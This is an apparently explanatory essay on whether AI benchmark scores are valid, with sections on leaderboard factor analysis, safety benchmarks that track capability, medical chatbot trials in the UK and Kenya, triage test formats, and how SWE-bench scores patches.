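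*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same practice by training it on examples from a benchmark before testing it. When 61 models were trained this way for each of 24 benchmarks, the average τ between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs of models ranked in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Hardt's thesis about stable rankings therefore holds fairly well for language models, but only after this extra training, which ordinary leaderboards omit.

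Wang and Heckel reached a similar result with much less training data. They gave each model one solved example, then trained it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding answers that matched the one it gave most often. The rankings on GSM8K and MathQA became much more alike. In published results, versions of one 7-billion-parameter model with specialised training for reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points. After Wang and Heckel trained all of these models with their method, the gap nearly vanished, although a version trained on a stronger model's answers kept a lead.

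This is evidence against the gain claim if "gain" means better reasoning. Users might still benefit from the 27 points, because most people, such as someone typing a question into a chatbot, use a model as released and cannot train it first. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is the better guide to performance at release, and present their rankings as a measure of what models could achieve after further training. An insurance company with thousands of old letters to train on might want those rankings.

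Equal practice is also hard to define. Wang and Heckel gave one small model 1,000 practice examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the source. *Leaderboard Incentives* still offers a theoretical argument for training every model before the test. It treats developers as players in a game and proves that they have no stable set of strategies under today's benchmarks, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. Under mild conditions, training every model before the test produces exactly one stable outcome, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. However, "quality" is a quantity inside the mathematical model, and the proof does not connect it to usefulness.

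### Combining many tests into one ranking

General leaderboards also have to combine many tasks into one ranking, a problem ImageNet did not have. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models, and no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement.

Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A comes first and model B second on two tasks, and they swap places on the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Two new models then enter. Both finish behind A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third, which pushes A down to fourth on that task. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither model's scores have changed.

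Averaging raw scores avoids this, but it treats a point on one task as equal to a point on another. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models. He concludes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years do not extend to these leaderboards.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

If scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, such reversals should be confined to closely matched models. Factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for mental tests, measures how far this is true. It starts from the correlations between all pairs of tests and looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce them. With one factor, and with every test put on the same scale, the model is:

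score on a benchmark = loading × factor + a part specific to that benchmark

The loading measures how closely the benchmark follows the factor. If two benchmarks share only this factor and have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If pairs of benchmarks correlate more than the product of their loadings, the analyst adds another factor. The common variance is the variation that all the factors together account for.

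Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting for how long it reasons. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

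These figures support the use of general leaderboards, since a model that does well on graduate-level science questions will usually do well on programming and long documents too. But release dates explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505), so a leaderboard that compares models from different months partly ranks them by how recent they are.

A strong first factor does not establish that models have a single general ability. Programming and reading, for example, could be separate abilities that developers improve at the same time, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Zhu removed each score's linear trend over release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. It is therefore unclear how much of the general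 factor is a shared trend, and some of that trend is real improvement.

The average correlation also overstates how much help a buyer gets when choosing among similar models. Suppose two benchmarks correlate 0.79 across the whole field, and the buyer looks only at models whose scores on the first benchmark vary half as much. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation in this narrower group is

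0.79 × 0.5 ÷ √(1 − 0.79² + 0.79² × 0.5²), or about 0.54.

Zhu therefore recommends comparing models from the same release period. This removes the effect of age, but the remaining differences between models are smaller, which makes choosing among them harder.

### Two tests of whether economic benchmarks are distinct

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate economically valuable work. One is GDPval, a set of tasks from paid professions, and the other three involve operating a computer through typed commands, handling banking requests and using software tools. A buyer would have reason to give these benchmarks extra weight if they measured something that academic tests miss. Zhu tested whether they do using two methods, which gave opposite results.

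Zhu first checked how many dimensions the benchmark scores contain. The twelve standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 12, of which the strongest dimension accounted for 9.53 and the second for 0.91. Under a rule fixed in advance, Zhu kept a dimension only if its value exceeded the one that random data of the same size reach 5% of the time. This threshold was 1.57 for the second dimension, so only the first passed. By this rule, the economic benchmarks form no factor of their own. They do group together when three factors are used, but the rule does not support using three.

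Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, first with a plain average and then with three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the factors explained 80.8%. The typical error fell from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. Resampling the models suggested that this improvement was not due to chance.

Both answers can be right because the structural check tests whether a second dimension is large enough to distinguish from noise, while the predictive check tests whether extra detail improves predictions. Two models can have the same average even if one is better at exams and the other is better at long tasks with software. The average predicts the same economic score for both, while several factors can distinguish them. If such differences are small, they add too little shared variance to pass the structural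 threshold, which is high with only 96 configurations. Accounting for them can still reduce prediction errors slightly but consistently.

The improvement is weak evidence about economic work in particular, because using several factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, so the gain could come partly from their similarity to the hidden one. Linear methods predicted better with the extra factors, but two methods based on decision trees predicted worse. The tree methods fitted the data less well overall, which makes the linear result more credible but not conclusive.

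For comparison, release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. The average of the other benchmarks therefore has clear incremental validity over date and size, at least for predicting another benchmark. The separate factors add only about four percentage points to the variation that the average explains.

### Separating ability from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a larger but less varied set of results: 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns also found one dominant factor, but related it to model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

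| | Zhu | Kearns |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the main analysis | 96 configurations | 4,395 models |
| Tests | 12 benchmarks | 19 subtasks of one benchmark |
| Average correlation between tests | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 72% |
| What the first factor follows | Release date (R² = 0.505) | Model size (R² = 0.474) |
| After adjusting for it | Share falls to 59.6% | Average correlation falls to 0.48 |

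Kearns argues that earlier researchers mistook model size for an ability. Larger models have more capacity to learn, so size raises their scores on unrelated tasks together. Kearns therefore proposes a two-stage statistical model called "structured capabilities", in which size influences several hidden abilities and these abilities influence the scores, with room for error at both stages. It also relates ability to score with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because scores flatten near the level of guessing and near 100%.

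With both changes, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, commonsense reasoning, and keeping track of several steps. On this interpretation, the factor that looked like general ability mostly reflected model size.

But Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped relation and no term for size, and got almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The change of scale therefore explains the split, which weakens the claim that size created an illusory general factor. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. Benchmarks correlate positively in both studies, but the share of a "general factor" depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

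Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict performance on a new task. For each subtask, the statistical model learned from the weakest 80% of scores and predicted the strongest 20%. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that does not separate size from ability and 3.561 for size alone. Its advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Both methods did much better than size alone, so models of the same size differ in ways that carry over from one subtask to another.

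### Do commonsense benchmarks predict later tasks?

Factor analysis describes how benchmarks relate to one another, but developers more often rely on one benchmark as evidence of one skill. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this practice for common sense, the everyday knowledge of people and objects that speakers leave unstated. They used four well-known multiple-choice benchmarks: WinoGrande (whom or what an ambiguous word refers to), HellaSwag (what happens next), Social IQA (how people react) and Physical IQA (how to use objects). They also used a repaired version of each, which leaves out flawed questions or rewords the originals.

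The researchers tested 23 open models from six families on all eight benchmarks and on eight further tasks that call for similar knowledge. The further tasks included working out what a character wrongly believes, recognising indirect requests and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible. If the benchmarks measure common sense, models that do well on them should also do well on the further tasks.

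The benchmarks predicted scores most consistently on False Beliefs and on TRIP, the task about physical events. To test prediction for unfamiliar models, Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and applied it to the sixth. With commonsense scores included, the formula explained up to 48% of the variation in accuracy on False Beliefs and 45% on TRIP. It also had some success with presupposition, the unstated assumptions behind a sentence. Its predictions for sarcasm and for a task about emotions in conversation were worse than guessing the average score every time. Several benchmarks correlated negatively with one of the two performance measures on a task about implied meaning.

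A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a later task by six places on average. In two unrelated rankings of 23 models, the average difference would be about 7.7 places, so the benchmarks were only modestly better than chance across all the tasks. The top three models also rarely matched. Their overlap, measured as shared models divided by all the models in either top three, averaged at most 0.25, where sharing one model gives 0.2 and sharing two gives 0.5.

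The benchmarks' names were also poor guides to what they predicted. Overall, social and physical benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks of their own type than with tasks of the other type. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests of grammar, science and mathematics, no correlation remained statistically significant. The 23 models may have been too few to detect one, but the result does not support the claim that the benchmarks measure a separate commonsense skill.

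Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors. Three of the repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had. This is understandable, because removing questions that are equally hard for all models does not change their order. The exception was WinoWhat, a rewording of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had helped to produce. WinoGrande's ranking of the models correlated at 0.88 with their ranking on False Beliefs, but WinoWhat's correlated at only 0.35. A repaired benchmark may have better content validity without being a better predictor, so researchers who publish one should also test whether it predicts anything better than the original did.

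Noise in the later tasks explains some of the weak results. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. However, the benchmarks predicted TRIP scores fairly well but failed to predict sarcasm scores, even though both tasks had about 100 questions. The models were fairly old, and the researchers scored them by the probability they assigned to each answer option instead of having them write replies, so the findings may not apply to current chatbots in conversation.

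### Tests labelled "safety"

A high correlation with general ability is convenient when a benchmark is used to rank models by overall strength, but it is a problem when the benchmark is supposed to measure something else. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, computed a general capability score for dozens of models from ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the models' scores on tests labelled "safety". Many of those tests correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed, but the check is still useful for new benchmarks.

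If a safety benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 and correlates 0.90 with general capability, then capability accounts for 81% of the variation in its scores and random error for 10%. That leaves at most 9% for anything specific to safety. A ranking on this benchmark would be almost the same as a general ranking, so a buyer who already had the general one would learn little from it.

The benchmark's content can be sound despite the correlation. More capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes in advice about medicines, for example, so a higher score would reflect a real benefit. It would still be poor evidence that a safety method works. A low correlation with capability is not enough for validity either, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one. Besides discriminant validity, a benchmark needs evidence that its scores predict the harm in question.

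### Agreement among benchmarks and usefulness

None of these studies measures outcomes for users. The general factor summarises agreement among benchmarks, and even the later tasks in Gevers and Daelemans's study are small test sets with fixed answers. Zhu's economic benchmarks resemble work more closely, but Zhu relates them only to other columns of the same leaderboard and leaves open whether any of the scores predict performance in real professional work.

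Treating the twelve benchmarks as items in one long test, with an average correlation of 0.79, gives a coefficient α of 12 × 0.79 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.79), or about 0.98. The combined score is therefore an extremely consistent measure of whatever the benchmarks share. That could include skill that helps users, but also familiarity with tests, skill at questions with checkable answers, or a recent release date. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would bring α closer to 1 but would not distinguish between these possibilities.

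In the BenchAlign study, the plain average over benchmarks barely predicted which large models the reward models preferred. This is one reason not to assume that what benchmarks measure in common is usefulness. Even a ranking that holds across many benchmarks may change almost completely when success is measured by something other than benchmarks.

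## Medical exam scores and the people who ask for medical advice

Medicine offers outside measures that general leaderboards lack. Researchers have studied language models answering exam questions, advising members of the public, and helping clinic staff treat patients. In all three settings, the construct of interest is useful medical help.

### MedQA and other medical benchmarks

MedQA, the most widely used benchmark for medical question answering, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph of clinical language and offers a few possible diagnoses or treatments. The metric is accuracy, and human candidates need about 60% to pass. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, reached 96%.

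*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but only 45% to 69% on tests that imitate clinical practice. The review concludes that exam scores are misleading evidence that a model is ready for clinical use. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the percentages measure different things. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations, grades answers against physicians' criteria, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of patients would get bad advice. Most tests of practice also involve no patients. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 761 evaluations in which only 5% used data from real patient care.

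A medical exam question leaves out much of what makes medical advice difficult. In the question, someone has already interviewed the patient, picked out the relevant findings and put them into medical terms. A person at home with a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention, and then what to do with the answer.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

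Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios describing everyday symptoms, along with irrelevant details. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based this choice on. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

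| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

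People who used a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, who did not use one. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if 33% of model users named one, about 46% of the control group would have. The control group was also better at naming the most dangerous conditions.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

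The level claim clearly fails here, whether the score comes from an exam or from the scenarios themselves. The results also count against the gain claim. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. But the reported test statistics imply that users of both models chose correctly at rates within about two points of the control group's, so they gained almost none of that advantage. Three models are too few to test whether better-scoring models are generally more useful.

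The trial's participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. On the other hand, they had a clear written description of their symptoms. The scoring favoured long lists, because one correct condition was enough. Participants who used a model named only 1.33 conditions on average, so part of the gap between their scores and the models' may come from the difference in list length.

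### Where the information was lost

The table shows two drops in accuracy between the model and the user's answer. Models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they saw the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other possibilities.

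The second loss was larger. Many users left a relevant condition out of their answer even when it had come up in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions users finally named, 38.7% were right. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

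The models made this harder by giving inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

To check whether MedQA could have predicted these problems, the researchers selected 236 of its questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the two rates were largely uncorrelated across scenarios. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Only six covered tinnitus, for example, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 16 points, which is enough noise to hide a moderate correlation.

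### Simulated patients as a substitute for people

Trials with people are slow, so many researchers have one language model play the patient and another the doctor. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, with GPT-4o playing a patient who had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients picked the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the results for human participants.

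Simulated patients also varied far less than people did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their results predicted human results only weakly. For users of GPT-4o, the regression coefficient was 0.33, so when simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, people did only about 10 points better. The coefficients for the other two models were similar or lower, and all three were imprecise. Simulated and human results for naming conditions were unrelated.

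Researchers still use simulated patients. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of whether models give in to patients' own beliefs about their diagnosis, compares nine models with the same simulated patient. This prevents differences between patients from affecting the comparison and lets researchers control exactly what the patient believes. But if a simulated patient describes symptoms more completely than real patients do, a model that is good at drawing out missing information gains little from that skill. The models could then rank differently than they would with real patients.

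### Evidence on newer models

The Oxford trial ran from August to October 2024, and its three models are long out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions, so the gaps are probably a different size for them. But one of the trial's researchers argues, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that tests of newer models on patient triage suggest the same problems remain.

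Some of that evidence comes from tests without users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested whether 22 ChatGPT models could tell if 45 cases needed emergency care, other medical care or only self-care. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall, although some reasoning models had become better at recognising when self-care was enough. These results suggest that models still have trouble judging urgency, but they cannot show whether users now supply more information or choose better among the suggestions.

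*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for a safety reason set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or complete up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about whether the chatbot helped patients more than the usual interview would have.

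### From written answers to clinics in Kenya

In clinics, a trained person mediates between the model and the patient, which could prevent some of the losses seen in the Oxford trial. Three related studies from Kenya used increasingly direct measures of benefit.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five models and a group of 51 doctors to 507 short case descriptions written by Kenyan nurses. Experienced family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The models did better on nine of the 11. They averaged 4.25 to 4.72 for agreement with medical guidelines, compared with 2.86 for the doctors, and 4.16 to 4.68 for including all critical information, compared with 2.58 for the doctors.

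The comparison was uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. The doctors, most of whom had less than a year of experience, wrote by hand as if advising a nurse, and their median answer was 100 words long. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words. A short answer that leaves out what any nurse knows may be just as useful in a busy clinic, but it would lose points for omissions. The raters also agreed poorly, with κ between −0.10 and 0.55, perhaps partly because most model answers got a 4 or 5, so the ratings varied little.

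Both groups scored near the maximum for avoiding demographic bias. This is weak evidence for the distribution claim, because raters who see one answer at a time cannot tell whether a different patient with the same symptoms would get different advice. All the cases were also in English, although many Kenyan patients speak Swahili or another language with their nurse.

The second study took place in 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) evaluates AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the medical record while the officer fills it in. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but may ignore the advice. Penda gave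 the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped conduct it.

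The benefit also depended on how clinicians responded to the warnings. In the first month, they often left the problems flagged by red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues, and the effect on errors grew. GPT-4o's benchmark score would have been the same in both periods.

### A randomized trial with few failures

The third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It tested almost the same tool at 16 Penda clinics, randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolling 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of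 physicians judged each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the tool clearly improved the records. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with it, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

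The adjusted result favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool than without it. This can happen when the two groups are split differently between clinics. Suppose one clinic has a failure rate of 4% without the tool and 3% with it, and another has rates of 1% and 0.8%. If 60% of the tool group but only 30% of the control group go to the first clinic, the overall rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it, even though the tool helps at both clinics. In the trial, one clinic supplied 23% of the tool group and 9% of the control group. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it.

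A null result from nearly 10,000 patients may look like strong evidence that the tool does not help. However, when an outcome is rare, precision depends mainly on the number of failures:

standard error of the log odds ratio ≈ √(1/failures in one group + 1/failures in the other)

With 102 and 94 failures, this gives a standard error of 0.14. The thousands of patients who recovered add almost no precision. The actual standard error was about 0.17, partly because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. With a standard error that large, a tool that truly prevented a fifth of treatment failures would have produced a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

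Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for a tool that gives advice. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a trial would need about 110,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The researchers cite simulations that also put the number above 100,000, and they decided not to extend the trial. Their interval puts the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

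### Process measures and outcome measures

The trial's results differ depending on whether one measures the process of care, such as diagnoses and treatment plans, or patient outcomes. Process measures require far fewer patients because errors are common. The error reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply that physicians found a treatment error in roughly half of all visits.

That high error rate is also a reason for caution. If half of visits contain an error but treatment fails within two weeks in only 2%, then at most about one error in 25 leads to a failure. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. A tool could therefore remove many errors that reviewers would notice but have little effect on how soon patients get well.

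The physicians in both studies could see only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. The measured improvement also depended on the grader. Korom and colleagues found a 22% reduction in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 rated the visits, compared with 13% when physicians did.

However, fourteen-day outcomes miss some benefits. An unnecessary antibiotic rarely makes a patient come back within two weeks, but it costs money and contributes to resistance. In the trial, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Untreated high blood pressure may do no visible harm for years. For such conditions, a process measure is better if other research has already shown that the treatment works. Good records are not enough to support a general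 claim that a tool makes patients healthier.

Across the three Kenyan studies, the measured advantage became smaller or less certain as the measure came closer to patients' health. But the studies do not directly link benchmark scores to patient benefit, because the benchmark tested models other than the GPT-4o used in AI Consult and compared models with doctors instead of comparing clinicians with and without AI help.

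### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The scores so far have made models look more helpful than they proved to be, but a poor test can also make a model look less helpful than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, or advice on how urgently a patient needs care. They reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending a visit to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department.

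The percentage represents 33 of 64 responses, all based on four case descriptions of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers varied each description in 16 ways, such as by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's reassurance. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. The figure is therefore fairly good evidence about those two conditions but poor evidence about emergencies in general. The test was also inconclusive on fairness, because its results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

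The format drew the most criticism. The prompt told the model to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first compared this format with messages in a patient's own style, using 17 new scenarios and five other models. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the patient-style messages. In one asthma case, three of the models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could answer in prose.

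This first study changed several things at once, so the researchers ran a second one with all 60 original case descriptions and six models. Under-triage in the last column is measured on the same four emergency descriptions as in the original study.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
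| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Patient-style messages with prose answers had lost their earlier advantage and now scored lowest, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves triage. Their finding that format matters has become stronger, since under-triage of the same emergencies ranged from 17% to 50% across formats.

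Much of the 50% came from converting prose answers into a letter. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told patients to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the values were high or they could not check. Two language models used as judges often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe. The test therefore probably understates how good some of the advice was, although one physician's ratings of a small sample cannot establish how safe it is. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had no access to ChatGPT Health. Their criticism does not address another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings, that a banner offering a suicide helpline appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts.

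Other tests give different rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1 on 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems. Such rates can help compare models on the same test, but they do not measure how often a chatbot's users stay at home when they need emergency care.

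That rate depends on what users do with the advice. About 60% of the prose answers in the second study made the urgency depend on something the model did not know, but a single-message test ends before the patient can reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. Scripted replies would make the test fairer to the models, but they would also supply information that people in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out.

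## Coding benchmark scores and the work of software developers

Much of the evidence needed to check coding benchmarks against developers' work is already public. Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where people can report a fault (an issue) or propose a change to the code (a pull request). If a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, approve the change, they merge it into the project. Researchers have used these records to build coding benchmarks and to check them.

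### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran the tests without and then with the rest of each change, and kept the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

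The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines. It returns a patch, which specifies the lines to add and remove, and is not given the tests. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, with no human review of the code. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, check whether the patch breaks anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

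The score also depends on the scaffold, the software through which a model searches files, runs commands and corrects itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffold and other settings in February 2026. Two published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same team produced them in the same way.

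### Verified and Pro

Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a user reported that scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden test, a patch had to produce a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the original. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

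Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, to set harder tasks that models had not seen in training. They took public code only from projects whose licences make it legally risky for companies to train on it, and bought private code from start-ups. They also rewrote the issues and added lists of requirements, so that a model would not fail for lack of information.

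| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865, of which 731 are public |
| Projects | 12, all in Python | The same 12 | 41, in several languages |
| Size of the human fix | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average | One or two lines in 161 of the tasks | 107 lines in 4.1 files on average |
| Task description | Original issue | Original issue | Rewritten issue, requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect |

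The added requirements make the test fairer but less like ordinary work, where developers often have to work out what a vague request means. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified.

Scores on Pro fell sharply when the code was private. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks but only 9.1% of the start-ups' private tasks, while GPT-5 resolved 41.8% and 15.7%. The models were nearly tied on the public tasks, so a company choosing between them by that score would have missed GPT-5's clear advantage on private code. The size of the drop is uncertain because scores on the public tasks vary so much with the setup. OpenAI cites a leading score of only 23.3% on them from around the same time. Models also tended to do better in Python and Go than in other languages, so an average score, or a Python-only benchmark such as Verified, may overstate how well the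 models work for people who use JavaScript.

### Faults in the tests

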